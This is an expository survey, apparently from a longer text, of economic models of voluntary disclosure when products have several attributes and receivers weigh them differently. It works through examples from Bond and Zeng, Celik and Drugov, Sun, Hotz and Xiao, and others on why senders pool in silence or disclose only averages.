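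A and B would do better still if they could keep the safety of pooling but exclude Z. Both could truthfully claim that their scores add up to 4, which Z cannot. If the receiver thought the claim equally likely to come from either, it would earn them 1.41. But nobody sends this message in the equilibrium with silence, so the receiver may attribute it to A alone. The claim would then earn only 1, so neither type makes it.

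### Why extreme types stay silent

Bond and Zeng develop the theory of silence as insurance for firms that face investors. In their main example, a firm privately knows how variable its cash flow is and wants to sell securities, but it doesn't know whether its investors like or dislike variance. If it discloses a very high or very low variance, the price depends heavily on the investors' taste. A firm with middling variance faces little of this risk, because both kinds of investor value it about equally. In the equilibrium they describe, firms at both extremes stay silent and those in the middle disclose. Investors correctly conclude that a silent firm is at one of the extremes, but can't tell which. They base their price on an average of the extremes, so it varies much less with their tastes.

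A firm's variance is only one number, but the example fits the framework above if a firm's two scores are its values to the two kinds of investor. Suppose a high-variance firm scores (14,6), a low-variance firm (6,14) and a middling firm (10,10), and investors are equally likely to be of either kind. Every firm that discloses then has an expected price of 10, and only the risk differs. Suppose also that high-variance firms are twice as common as the other two types.

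If all the firms stay silent, investors expect (11, 9). The middling firm can get 10 for certain by disclosing, and does so if it dislikes risk at all. Investors then expect about (11.33, 8.67) from a silent firm, which makes silence slightly riskier. For an extreme firm, silence is still far safer than disclosure, which would bring 14 or 6. Here unraveling begins with the safest type and stops almost at once, because the high-variance and low-variance firms that remain offset each other in the average.

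The middling firm strictly prefers to disclose only because the mix of firms is uneven. With equal numbers of high-variance and low-variance firms, a silent firm would be worth 10 to everyone, the same as a middling firm that discloses. The cutoff for disclosure also depends on the mix. A rare firm at (11,9) would disclose too, since its price would vary by 1 in either direction if it disclosed and by 1.33 if it stayed silent, but a rare firm at (12,8) would not.

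Bond and Zeng see the same problem outside finance. A politician who could publish past tax returns may not know whether voters want to see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, which would excuse a small tax bill. A takeover target may not know whether its technology would complement or replace the bidder's. They cite the disclosures of business schools and restaurants as evidence for the general pattern.

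The published article, *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022), also uses the model to explain why some firms with diverse audiences do not disclose breakdowns of earnings, executive pay, or environmental and social performance. It adds that firms disclose less when rules require any disclosure to be fully public. The four-type example suggests a reason. A firm that can speak to one audience in private often knows what that audience wants, so silence loses its value as insurance. When everything it tells one audience also reaches the others, the firm is again uncertain about what its audience wants.

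### Whose dislike of risk matters

In Bond and Zeng's model, a sender who dislikes risk more discloses less. In the example with four types, let the payoff be *a*ʳ, where *r* is between 0 and 1 and a lower *r* means a stronger dislike of risk. A gets ½·4ʳ from proof and (5/3)ʳ from silence with B and C, so silence is at least as good when *r* is below about 0.79. At *r* = 0.5, A and B stay in the pool. At *r* = 0.9, proof is worth 1.74 and silence 1.58, so A and B leave. A slight dislike of risk is therefore not enough to keep them in this pool, because C lowers its average.

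The receiver's risk aversion has the opposite effect. In the four-type example, an undisclosed product may be worth 4, 0 or 1 to a receiver, and so far he has paid the average, 5/3. Suppose instead that he, like the sender, judges outcomes by their square roots. The average of √4, √0 and √1 is 1, so the gamble is worth the same to him as a sure quality of 1. If he pays only 1, silence is worth 1 to the sender, and A, B and C no longer gain by it. If he judges by fourth roots, he pays only 0.42, silence is worth 0.65 to the sender, and all three disclose.

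Silence shifts risk from the sender to the receiver. When the sender discloses, the receiver knows what he is getting, but the sender risks meeting a receiver whose weights don't favor the product. A silent sender gets a steady price, while the receiver risks getting a product that doesn't suit him. The more receivers dislike that risk, the less they will pay when senders stay silent, and the more senders will disclose. A study that measured only one side's attitude to risk could therefore predict too much or too little silence.

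Jeroen Suijs's earlier working paper, *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, treats disclosure as a way of sharing risk. The firm withholds relatively good news to avoid risking a negative response from the investor, and discloses relatively bad news because silence would then be too risky. *Voluntary disclosure of information when firms are uncertain of investor response* (Suijs, 2007) studies a firm that needs capital from an investor who can also choose a risk-free asset or another risky project. The firm discloses average news to draw the investor's money away from the risk-free asset, and withholds both good and bad news. In this second model, as in Bond and Zeng's, firms at both extremes stay silent, but in the first only the better firms do. Uncertainty about the response can therefore produce different patterns of silence, depending on the receiver's alternatives and who bears the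 risk.

Celik and Drugov (2022), in *Score Disclosure*, describe another pattern, from Giorgio Martini's *Multidimensional Disclosure* (2018). Martini lets each type disclose everything or nothing and assumes convex preferences, which in economics usually means a preference for balanced mixtures over extremes. Types that are high on both attributes pool by staying silent, and all others disclose fully. In the four-type example, by contrast, D does fairly well on both attributes and discloses, while the lopsided A and B are silent. Martini's pattern can't arise from a payoff *U*(*q*) that rises with each attribute, because if only the best types were silent, a type with low scores would gain by joining them. Still, his result is a reason not to assume that the silent types are always the lopsided ones.

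The examples with a concave payoff all require that the sender still face risk after everyone has responded. Suppose A sells to a large crowd, half of whom care about each attribute, and its payoff is the square root of the average price it receives. If A discloses, half the buyers pay 4 and half pay 0, so the average is almost certainly 2. A's payoff is then 1.41, the same as D's, and A will not stay in a pool that gives it 1.29. Silence is useful as insurance when there is one decisive receiver, or when many receivers are likely to want the same thing, as when an electorate's mood or a fashion among investors is hard to predict.

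### Approval thresholds

Silence can also benefit a sender that does not dislike risk, if the receiver can only say yes or no. Limited choices weaken unraveling even when quality has only one dimension. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that a consumer often chooses between a few products, and a policymaker between a few policies, so better news does not always lead to a better response. It credits earlier work by Giovannoni and Seidmann and by Titova and Zhang with showing that this can allow pooling.

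Consider the five sellers with qualities 1 to 5 and a buyer who accepts anything with an expected quality of at least 2.5. If all five stay silent, he expects a quality of 3 and accepts. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 gain, because he would reject them if he knew their quality. The other three lose nothing, because he would accept them either way, so they have no reason to disclose. With two attributes and unknown weights, every type can gain from silence.

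Suppose there are two equally common types, (1,0) and (0,1). The receiver puts weight *w* on the first attribute and 1 − *w* on the second, and the sender thinks *w* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver approves if the expected value reaches a threshold, and the sender cares only about maximizing the chance of approval.

With a threshold of 0.4, a sender who proves (1,0) wins approval if *w* is at least 0.4, and a sender who proves (0,1) wins approval if 1 − *w* is at least 0.4. Each has a probability of 0.6. If both types of sender stay silent, the receiver expects (½,½), which is worth ½ to him whatever his weights are. This is above the threshold, so he always approves, and silence raises the probability of approval from 0.6 to 1.

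With a threshold of 0.6, disclosure succeeds with probability 0.4, while silence always fails because the average quality of ½ is too low for every receiver. If the threshold is low enough for the average to pass, silence wins over every receiver, and disclosure can only lose those who put little weight on the sender's strong dimension. With a high threshold, only receivers who put a lot of weight on that dimension will approve, and only if the sender discloses it.

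Full disclosure is an equilibrium at both thresholds, because if the receiver attributes silence to (1,0), silence has the same chance of approval as proof. At 0.6, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, because any message that leaves the receiver unsure of the sender's type has a lower chance of approval than proof. At 0.4, silence by both types is also an equilibrium, and both types do better in it than under full disclosure.

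The result at 0.4 does not require (1,0) and (0,1) to be equally common. If (1,0) is twice as common, the receiver expects (2/3, 1/3) from a silent sender and approves if *w* is at least 0.2, so silence still leads to approval with probability 0.8. If the two types are equally common, the pool can also include a type (0,0) with probability up to one fifth. The mean on each attribute is then still at least 0.4, so the receiver approves all three types.

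Silence leaves the receiver worse off here. Suppose the threshold of 0.4 is the value of his best alternative and his *w* is 0.1. If both types disclose, he approves (0,1), which is worth 0.9 to him, and takes the alternative when he sees (1,0), for an average of 0.65. If both are silent, he approves everything and gets an average of 0.5. Approval is still the right choice given what he knows, because the alternative would give him only 0.4.

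This result is just as strong when the seller faces a crowd, whereas a crowd weakened it with a concave payoff. If each member of a large crowd decides separately, the probability that a single buyer buys becomes the share of the crowd that buys. At a threshold of 0.4, the seller wins 60 percent of the crowd by disclosing and all of it by staying silent, however predictable the crowd's tastes are.

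The jump from 0.6 to 1 depends on assuming that the weights add up to 1, because this makes every receiver value the average product at exactly ½. In Celik and Drugov's model, each buyer's weights on the two attributes are independent, so some buyers value both attributes highly and others value neither. Suppose each weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the threshold is a fixed price.

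| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Silence, weights that add up to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Silence, independent weights | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Silence still helps the seller at the lower threshold and hurts the seller at the higher one, but the effect is much smaller. A buyer who puts little weight on both attributes rejects the product whatever the seller discloses.

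Celik and Drugov prove the general version for a seller who can reveal either both qualities or only their average. The seller prefers to reveal only the average if the fixed price is below the average quality, and both qualities if the price is above it. For example, they predict that in countries where the state sets tuition low enough, universities will mostly publish average scores instead of more precise information. Students then know less about what they are choosing, but more of them enroll.

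## How sellers disclose when buyers weigh attributes differently

Most sellers choose a price as well as what to disclose, and can adjust the price to what they have told buyers, though a university whose tuition the state sets can only choose what to disclose. In the main model of Celik and Drugov, a monopolist makes both choices. It knows its product's scores on two attributes, *q*₁ and *q*₂, which lie between 0 and 1. The buyer knows only that the scores are independent draws from the same distribution. He values the product at *θ*₁*q*₁ + *θ*₂*q*₂, where the *θ*s are his weights. The seller knows only that the weights are independent draws from a single distribution between 0 and 1. It sends a true but possibly vague message and names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller is risk-neutral and production costs nothing, so it maximizes the price times the probability of a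 sale.

### Why balance raises profit

The products (1,0) and (½,½) have the same average score. If each weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer who knows that the product is (1,0) values it at *θ*₁, his weight on the first attribute, and buys at price *p* with probability 1 − *p*. The seller's profit, *p*(1 − *p*), is highest at a price of ½, where half of all buyers buy and profit is 0.25.

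The balanced product is worth (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)/2 to a buyer, who refuses it if his weights add up to less than 2*p*. For prices up to ½, the buyers who refuse fill a corner triangle of area 2*p*² in the unit square of possible weights. The seller's profit is *p*(1 − 2*p*²), which is highest when 6*p*² = 1, at a price of about 0.41. At that price, two-thirds of buyers buy and profit is about 0.27.

| Price | Share who buy (1,0) | Share who buy (½,½) |
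|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Buyers value both products at ½ on average. A buyer who cares little about the first attribute places a low value on (1,0), but he places a low value on (½,½) only if he cares little about both attributes. Similarly, only a buyer who cares a lot about both would pay close to 1 for (½,½). Values for (½,½), the balanced product, therefore cluster around ½, so it sells better than (1,0) at prices below ½ and worse at prices above it. At a price of ½ the two sell equally well, so the balanced product earns more only because its seller gains by cutting the price.

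Celik and Drugov show that balance is an advantage whenever the distribution of each weight is symmetric and log-concave (roughly, it has a single peak and thin tails), not only when it is uniform. The proof uses the fact that a monopolist with no costs never charges more than the average value, *m*. At a price of *m*, half of buyers buy, so a small increase gains ½ per unit of increase but loses *m* times the density of buyers who are just willing to pay *m*. That density is at its peak, so it is at least 1/(2*m*), its height if values were spread evenly from 0 to 2*m*. The loss is therefore at least ½, and the increase isn't profitable. Since the best price for a lopsided product is at or below the average value, a balanced product sells at least as well at that price, and its seller can do better still by adjusting the price.

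With the total held at 1, profit rises as the scores become more even. It is 0.250 at (1,0), 0.253 at (0.8,0.2), 0.267 at (0.6,0.4) and 0.272 at (½,½). The incentive grows with the number of attributes. If a total of 1 is spread evenly over very many attributes, almost every buyer's value is close to ½. The seller can then charge slightly less than ½ and sell to nearly everyone, earning almost 0.5, twice the profit from (1,0).

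These gains depend on how buyers' tastes vary. If each buyer cares equally about both attributes, so that *θ*₁ = *θ*₂, he values (1,0) and (½,½) the same, and balance has no advantage. If the weights always add up to 1, as in the earlier approval example, all buyers value (½,½) equally, and it earns 0.5 even with only two attributes.

### The total unravels and the mix stays hidden

A seller with a lopsided product can get buyers to value it as a balanced one by proving only its average score. Suppose a product has two attributes, each independently equal to 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability. If the seller proves only that the average is ½, the product is equally likely to be (1,0), (0,1) or (½,½). The buyer then expects ½ on each attribute and values the product as if it were (½,½).

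| Average score | Products | Profit from exact proof | Profit from proving only the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 0.75 | (1,½), (½,1) | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | (½,½) | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | (1,0), (0,1) | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| 0.25 | (½,0), (0,½) | 0.125 | 0.136 |
| 0 | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |

No seller does better by proving its exact product, so score disclosure is an equilibrium by the earlier test. The average unravels just as quality does on a single scale, but sellers with the same average pool, so the buyer learns nothing about their mix. Economists call an attribute vertical if all buyers want more of it, and horizontal if buyers disagree about what is best. Here both attributes are vertical, but the mix is horizontal because buyers disagree about which mix is best.

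Complete silence is not an equilibrium. If all nine sellers were silent, the buyer would expect (½,½) and each seller would earn 0.272. The sellers of (1,1), (1,½) and (½,1) can earn more by proving both attributes. Once they do, a silent seller earns 0.181, so the three sellers whose products average ½ disclose as well. A silent seller then earns 0.091, and the sellers of (½,0) and (0,½) also disclose. If sellers could choose only between proving both attributes and staying silent, full disclosure would therefore be the only outcome. To hide the mix of attributes, they need a way to prove the average on its own.

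Yet a seller that always stayed silent would earn 0.272 on average over the nine products, the same as under score disclosure. Celik and Drugov prove that the seller earns the same average under every rule that leaves the buyer expecting equal scores on the two attributes. A seller that could commit to a rule before learning its quality would therefore be indifferent between silence and score disclosure. But the seller decides after learning its quality, when a good product gives it a reason to disclose, so silence can't be sustained.

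Full disclosure remains an equilibrium. If buyers expect sellers to prove each attribute exactly, they may assume that a seller who proves only the average has the most lopsided product with that average. For example, if the seller of (0.6,0.2) proves only that its average is 0.4, buyers may assume the product is (0.8,0). The seller would then earn 0.200, compared with 0.204 if it proved both attributes exactly. Many other equilibria also exist, including one in which the seller reveals only how much its product would earn if it proved each attribute exactly. However, the refinement that Celik and Drugov apply favors score disclosure over full disclosure.

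A simple average hides the mix of attributes best when buyers don't know which attribute is likely to be stronger. Here the two scores come from the same distribution, so a buyer who learns only the average expects the same score on each attribute. If he knew that products tend to be stronger on the first attribute, an average of ½ might lead him to expect (0.6, 0.4). The seller of (½, ½) would then earn 0.267 by proving only its average and 0.272 by proving both scores, so it would leave the pool.

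Smolin (2020), in *Disclosure and Pricing of Attributes*, gives the monopolist more power by letting it offer buyers a menu of statistical experiments about the attributes, each with its own price. The experiments that maximize its revenue all belong to a class of linear disclosure policies. As Celik and Drugov point out, though, this seller announces its plan before the attributes are determined, so it doesn't face the incentive to disclose that prevents sellers from staying silent in their model.

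### Production costs and buyers' gains

If each unit costs something to make, the seller has to charge more, and a price above the average value turns balance into a disadvantage. With uniform weights, a seller of (1,0) that can also prove only an average of ½ earns the following.

| Cost per unit | Profit from proving (1,0) | Profit from proving only the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
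| 0.10 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.037 |

The switch occurs at a production cost of about 0.14. When the cost is high, the seller depends on the few buyers who will pay a lot, and it attracts more of them by showing that the product is excellent in one respect. At intermediate costs, sellers of very lopsided products disclose their exact attributes, while sellers of fairly balanced ones reveal only the average. When disclosure is costly, sellers of good products disclose and sellers of bad ones pool. A production cost has nearly the opposite effect, because the sellers that hide their mix of attributes are those with high quality relative to their costs.

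Buyers may gain or lose when a monopolist hides the mix, because it also changes its price. At a fixed price they would always lose, since they would choose with less information. If every product with an average of ½ were (1,0) or (0,1), score disclosure would lower the price from 0.50 to 0.41. Average consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers' values exceed what they pay, would rise from 0.125 to 0.137. If the products were (0.6,0.4) and (0.4,0.6), the price would rise slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41, and the surplus would fall from 0.144 to 0.137.

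### When full disclosure is the only outcome

In Koessler and Renault's model, a match function gives each product's value to each kind of buyer. They find a condition on this function that is necessary and sufficient for full disclosure to be the only outcome, whatever the costs and prior beliefs. The condition allows for differences in quality and some differences in taste.

With two products and two kinds of buyer, whose types are independent, full disclosure is the only outcome if both kinds of buyer prefer the same product, because its seller will always leave a pool. It is also the only outcome if both products are worth more to the same kind of buyer, even if the buyers disagree about which product is better.

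Suppose half of buyers are gamers and half are office workers. A fast laptop is worth 10 to a gamer and 4 to an office worker, and a light one is worth 8 and 6. The fast laptop earns 5 per potential buyer if the seller charges 10 and sells only to gamers. The light one earns 6 if the seller charges 6 and sells to everyone. If the two laptops are equally common and both sellers are silent, gamers expect a laptop to be worth 9 and office workers expect it to be worth 5, so a seller can earn at most 5, by charging 5. The seller of the light laptop therefore discloses.

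This works because gamers are always willing to pay more than office workers. The seller either sells to everyone at the office workers' value or sells only to gamers at theirs, whichever earns more. The profit from each option is linear in the laptop's expected values, and the maximum of two linear functions is convex. Sellers that pool therefore cannot earn more on average than they would by disclosing, so Milgrom's adding-up argument applies again.

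Now suppose one laptop is worth 10 to gamers and 4 to office workers, and the other is worth 4 to gamers and 10 to office workers. A seller that proves which laptop it has earns 5. If both sellers are silent, every buyer will pay 7 for a laptop, so each seller earns 7. Silence is an equilibrium for some mix of products and buyers whenever buyers disagree about the products, each product appeals most to a different kind of buyer, and every product is worth something to everyone.

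The products (1,0) and (0,1) appeal to different buyers in this way. That difference alone doesn't guarantee that score disclosure is an equilibrium, so Celik and Drugov had to prove it. Koessler and Renault give a separate sufficient condition for a second equilibrium to exist, but the score model doesn't meet it, and their result is for a model with finitely many types.

Koessler and Renault also find that full disclosure is always an equilibrium when product and buyer types are independent, so that a seller learns nothing about its buyer from knowing its product. If all products also cost the same to make, the seller's payoff is type-independent, so silence has a worst-case type, as before.

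### Hiding a matter of taste

Sun (2011), in *Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes*, separates a product's quality from its horizontal attribute. Buyers already know the quality, *v*, but only the monopolist knows the horizontal attribute, which is a location between 0 and 1. Buyers are spread evenly along the same line, and each values the product at *v* minus the distance between his location and the product's. The location could represent a magazine's balance of text and pictures, or how a product's strengths are spread over several attributes.

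Suppose the product is equally likely to be at 0 or at 1. If the seller reveals that it is at 0, a buyer at point *c* values it at *v* − *c*. For quality *v* up to 2, the best price is *v*/2 and profit is *v*²/4. If the seller is silent, each buyer expects the product to be half a unit away, because it is equally likely to be *c* or 1 − *c* away. Every buyer then values it at *v* − ½, so the seller can charge that price and sell to all of them.

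| Quality *v* | Profit if location disclosed | Profit from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Silence becomes more profitable than disclosure once quality passes 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A mediocre product sells only to people whom it suits well, so its seller has to help them find it. A good product can sell to everyone, and disclosure would put off the buyers whom it suits least. At a quality of 1, the seller's problem is the same as in the case of (1,0) and (0,1) with weights that add up to 1.

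When the product may be anywhere on the line, Sun finds that in any equilibrium with partial disclosure, sellers near the middle disclose and those near either end stay silent. In the most profitable equilibrium that treats both ends alike, the silent region grows or stays the same size as quality rises. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium at every quality, because buyers can assume that a silent seller is at one end. Levent Celik's *Information Unraveling Revisited* (2014) also studies a product whose hidden attribute is a location on a line, and finds that equilibria typically involve partial disclosure.

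Sun offers some evidence from magazines. Of the 100 that sold best on Amazon in November 2006, 49 offered free trials, which reveal a magazine's style. Only 4 of the 13 that had recently won a major award for general excellence offered them. Award winners were less likely to offer trials, as predicted, but at the general rate about six of the 13 would have done so, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

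The pattern reverses if buyers don't know the quality either and the seller must reveal both facts or neither. Better sellers are then more likely to disclose, because silence hides their quality too. But even the best may stay silent. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8 and the product is again at one end or the other. If every seller is silent, buyers expect a quality of 1 and pay ½. A seller of quality 1.2 would earn only 0.36 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If the two qualities are instead 1.8 and 0.2, silence still earns ½, but the better seller discloses because it can earn 0.81.

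Sun suggests that a maker of excellent products may therefore disclose everything while it is unknown and stop once it has a reputation, while a maker of poor ones may do the reverse. Sun expects that if sellers could reveal quality without location, good sellers would always prove their quality but reveal their location only if it were near the middle. As in the score model, buyers would learn about what they all want but not about what they disagree on.

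### Rivals who hide high quality

In the models so far, the seller wants buyers to think well of its product, but a better reputation can hurt a seller that has a rival. Hotz and Xiao place two firms at opposite ends of a line, A at 0 and B at 1, and let each have high or low quality with equal probability. Both firms know both qualities. Some buyers, called quality-satisficers, want only adequate quality, while quality-lovers will pay more for better quality. Buyers also pay to travel to a firm. A parameter measures how strongly quality-lovers are concentrated near B, from 0, where both kinds of buyer are equally common everywhere, to 1, where everyone at B's end is a quality-lover and nobody at A's end is.

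Suppose the travel cost is 1 for the full length of the line, high quality is worth 0.8 more than low quality to a quality-lover, and B has proved high quality. If A proves high quality too, the firms differ only in location. If A is silent and buyers keep their initial estimate of its quality, quality-lovers value its product at 0.4 less than B's. With these values, the model gives the following results.

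| A's choice | A's price | A's market share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove high quality | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stay silent, no sorting | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Stay silent, full sorting | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

With full sorting, A's silence raises both firms' prices because fewer buyers are close to switching. When B seems better, a satisficer who is undecided between the firms lives closer to B than an undecided quality-lover does. Few satisficers live near B and few quality-lovers live near A, so a price cut wins few customers and neither firm has much reason to make one. If A proved it was as good as B, more buyers would be undecided and the firms would compete harder on price.

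In this example, A does better by staying silent about high quality once the degree of sorting exceeds about 0.57. It also stays silent about low quality, because proof of that would drive the quality-lovers away. Buyers therefore learn nothing from A's silence and are right to keep their initial estimate. Hotz and Xiao acknowledge that full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If buyers assume that a silent firm has low quality, a high-quality A has to prove its quality.

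### Rivals who disclose everything

Price competition can also drive firms to disclose. In a simpler example, two firms sell one product each, (1,0) and (0,1), and buyers don't know which firm sells which. Each buyer's weights add up to 1, with every split equally likely, and either product is worth an extra ½ to him. If both firms are silent, their products look identical, and competition drives the price down to zero. If either firm reveals which product is which, each can charge 1, sell to the half of buyers who prefer its product, and earn 0.5. A monopolist selling one of these products to the same buyers would prefer silence, because it would earn 1 by staying silent and only about 0.56 by disclosing.

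Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Competitive Disclosure of Multiple Product Attributes*, study two firms whose products have two vertical attributes. Each firm knows both products and can publish a truthful comparison, such as a third-party review, that reveals all their differences. Firm A leads by *a* on the first attribute and by *b* on the second, where a negative *b* means that B leads. A's lead on the first attribute is always the larger difference. Every buyer buys one product or the other. As long as *b* is no more than half of *a*, the profits are

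A: (2*a* − *b*)² / 9(*a* − *b*)  and  B: (*a* − 2*b*)² / 9(*a* − *b*)

If disclosure is free, buyers learn everything in every equilibrium. Each firm's profit is convex because it is a squared linear expression divided by a positive linear one. Pooling therefore cannot raise a firm's profit above the average of what it would earn by disclosing. Suppose that *a* is 4 and *b* is equally likely to be 2 or −2. If both firms are silent, buyers expect no difference on the second attribute, and A earns 1.78. If A discloses *b*, it earns 2.00 when *b* is 2 and 1.85 when *b* is −2. A therefore discloses even when B's product is better on the second attribute, because buyers who know that the products differ are less sensitive to price. B would prefer to hide a *b* of 2, since it sells nothing when buyers know about it, but it can't stop A from disclosing it.

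Firms want their products to look different both in Hotz and Xiao's model and in that of Dearden and colleagues. They withhold information in the first, where silence makes the products look more different, and disclose it in the second, where silence makes them look more alike. Dearden and colleagues also contrast their result with a 2009 model by Oliver Board, in which firms have one vertical attribute and competition can prevent full disclosure even when disclosure is free, whereas adding a second attribute restores full disclosure.

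If disclosure has any cost, however small, firms leave some products undisclosed. In the earlier example with five separate qualities, firms could still disclose every product if the cost was small. Here quality varies continuously, so there are always some products that would cost a firm more to disclose than it would gain.

The leading firm, A, withholds information when the products are most alike, because it then faces the strongest competition. B withholds when its comparative advantage is weakest, that is, when it is nearly as far behind on its better attribute as on its worse one. Dearden and colleagues compare a family sedan with a sports sedan that always performs better but may be more or less comfortable. The maker of the sports sedan stays silent when its lead in performance is small and the two cars are about equally comfortable. The maker of the family sedan stays silent when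 its car is also the less comfortable one. Either firm can inform the whole market, so buyers remain uninformed only when both are silent.

An equilibrium with partial disclosure also exists, even when disclosure is free, if buyers draw no conclusion from silence and keep their initial expectations whenever neither firm discloses. Each firm then withholds any comparison that would earn it less than it earns under those expectations.

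### Taking away prices and rivals

These results depend on prices and competition to different degrees.

| Result | With fixed prices | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Celik and Drugov: the seller reveals only the average | Holds if the price is below the product's average value | Holds |
| Sun: a high-quality seller hides a matter of taste | Holds | Holds |
| Hotz and Xiao: a firm hides high quality | Fails | Fails |
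| Dearden and colleagues: free disclosure is always complete | Holds for everything that affects market shares | Fails |

If the price in Sun's example is fixed at 0.4, a silent seller's product of quality 1 is worth 0.5 to everyone, so everyone buys it. Only 60 percent would buy if they knew its location. At a quality of 0.8, a silent seller's product is worth 0.3, so nobody buys it, but 40 percent would buy if they knew its location. The higher-quality seller therefore still stays silent, even though it cannot set its price and has no competitor.

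The firm in Hotz and Xiao's model gains from silence only because its rival then charges more. In the example with full sorting, if both prices stay at 1, A sells to half the market when it proves high quality and to only 42 percent when silent. Without a rival, its profit would rise with the quality that buyers perceive, so it would have no reason to hide its quality.

With fixed prices, the firms that Dearden and colleagues describe would still disclose, but for a different reason. Every buyer buys from one of the two firms, so one firm gains market share only if the other loses it. A firm that would have a larger share if buyers knew the truth can publish the comparison. The argument requires that both firms know and can prove the facts about both products. A monopolist has no rival that could publish the comparison, so silence can again be an equilibrium if its buyers have opposed tastes.

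## Which equilibrium to expect, and how much the sender gains

In most of the models above, full disclosure and some form of pooling are both equilibria. Predicting what a seller will do therefore also requires an argument about which equilibrium the parties will settle on. In the example with types A = (4,0), B = (0,4), C = (1,1) and D = (2,2), A earns 1 if everyone discloses and 1.29 if A, B and C all stay silent.

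### When almost any outcome is an equilibrium

Ali and colleagues compare voluntary disclosure with information design, in which the sender commits to a disclosure policy before learning its type. For example, a seller might instruct a laboratory to publish only an average score, whatever the tests find. Commitment sets an upper limit on what disclosure can achieve, because a sender could always commit to whatever it does in equilibrium. Ali and colleagues prove that the converse nearly holds under three assumptions:

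- **No gain from proof.** As long as the receiver thinks the true type possible, the sender does at least as well as it would by proving its type.
- **Worst case.** Every message has a worst-case type.
- **Continuity.** Types vary continuously, so no single type has positive probability. The receiver's best attainable payoff also varies continuously with his beliefs, and when he is indifferent between actions, a slight change in beliefs can tip him either way.

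Under these assumptions, if some information policy achieves a pair of average payoffs for the sender and receiver, some equilibrium of the disclosure game comes arbitrarily close to that pair.

The proof begins with policies that sort the types into a finite number of groups. As before, each group can send a message that names exactly its members, and skeptical beliefs deter every other message. Members gain nothing by proving their type, so any such sorting is an equilibrium.

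The second step deals with policies that assign a type to different groups at random. In a disclosure game, a sender randomizes only when indifferent, so it would never accept the worse group. Instead, one can divide the type space into small cells and assign neighboring cells to different groups in the right proportions. Neighboring types are nearly alike, so average payoffs hardly change.

This second step fails if a few types are very common. Suppose a good is worth 3 to four-fifths of buyers and 2 to the rest, and buyers can prove their value to a monopolist. If he knows nothing about them, he charges 3. The best policy for buyers pools everyone who values the good at 2 with half of those who value it at 3. Charging 2 is then as profitable as charging 3, so he is willing to charge 2. But in a disclosure game, the other half would send the same message, and he would go back to charging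 3. Every equilibrium leaves the buyers with no surplus. Ali and colleagues show that the theorem holds approximately for a finite number of types if each is rare enough.

One application of the theorem is insurance, where lawmakers disagree about whether insurers should be able to use genetic test results that customers disclose. If customers can make partial statements, such as that their result is one of several, they may do almost as well as under their best information policy. But they may also end up in an equilibrium where they have to disclose everything, and they would then be better off if the law prohibited disclosure. Whether customers gain from being allowed to disclose therefore depends on which equilibrium follows.

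### Where the no-gain assumption holds

With a type-independent payoff that changes smoothly with beliefs, the no-gain assumption requires every type to earn the same from proof. If one type earned more than another, it would gain by proving itself when the receiver was almost certain that he faced the lower-earning type. Equal payoffs are not sufficient, because pooling may still be worse than proof for every type.

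| Example | No gain from proof? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who can prove her value to a monopolist | Yes | He charges whatever value she proves |
| Sellers of quality 1 to 5 | No | The best seller in any mixed pool gains by leaving |
| A, B and C with a square-root payoff | Yes | Each earns 1 from proof and at least 1 in any pool |
| The same types with D | No | D earns 1.41 from proof |
| (1,0) and (0,1), approval threshold 0.4 | Yes | Uncertainty never lowers the chance of approval |
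| (1,0) and (0,1), approval threshold 0.6 | No | The receiver rejects an even mixture |
| Sun's product at 0 or 1, with quality 1 | Yes | Uncertainty about location never lowers profit |
| Celik and Drugov's score model | No | Products with higher average scores earn more |

Most of the models with several attributes fall outside the theorem because some products are better than others on average. Examples with only two or three types also violate the continuity assumption, even when the sender never gains from offering proof.

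If the sender can gain by proving its type, it may be unable to get arbitrarily close to its commitment payoff. Ali and colleagues consider types spread evenly between 0 and 1, a receiver whose action equals the expected type, and a sender with a concave payoff. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. With a square-root payoff, the sender gets 0.67 on average, compared with 0.71 if it could commit to silence.

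### Comparing one equilibrium with another

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proposed a selection rule called undefeated equilibrium in 1993. Suppose no type sends a certain message in one equilibrium, but some types send it in a second, where they all do at least as well and at least one does better. Under the rule, the receiver should then attribute the message to those types, in proportion to how common they are. If the first equilibrium depends on a different interpretation, the second defeats it.

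Celik and Drugov apply this rule to score disclosure. Suppose buyers expect full disclosure, and a seller of (0.8,0) proves only that its average is 0.4. Under score disclosure, every seller with that average sends this message, and all of them earn more than under full disclosure except the seller of (0.4,0.4), which earns the same. Buyers should therefore expect 0.4 on each attribute, rather than assume the product is the most lopsided one. The seller of (0.8,0) then earns 0.218, compared with 0.200 from proving its exact quality, so full disclosure cannot be sustained.

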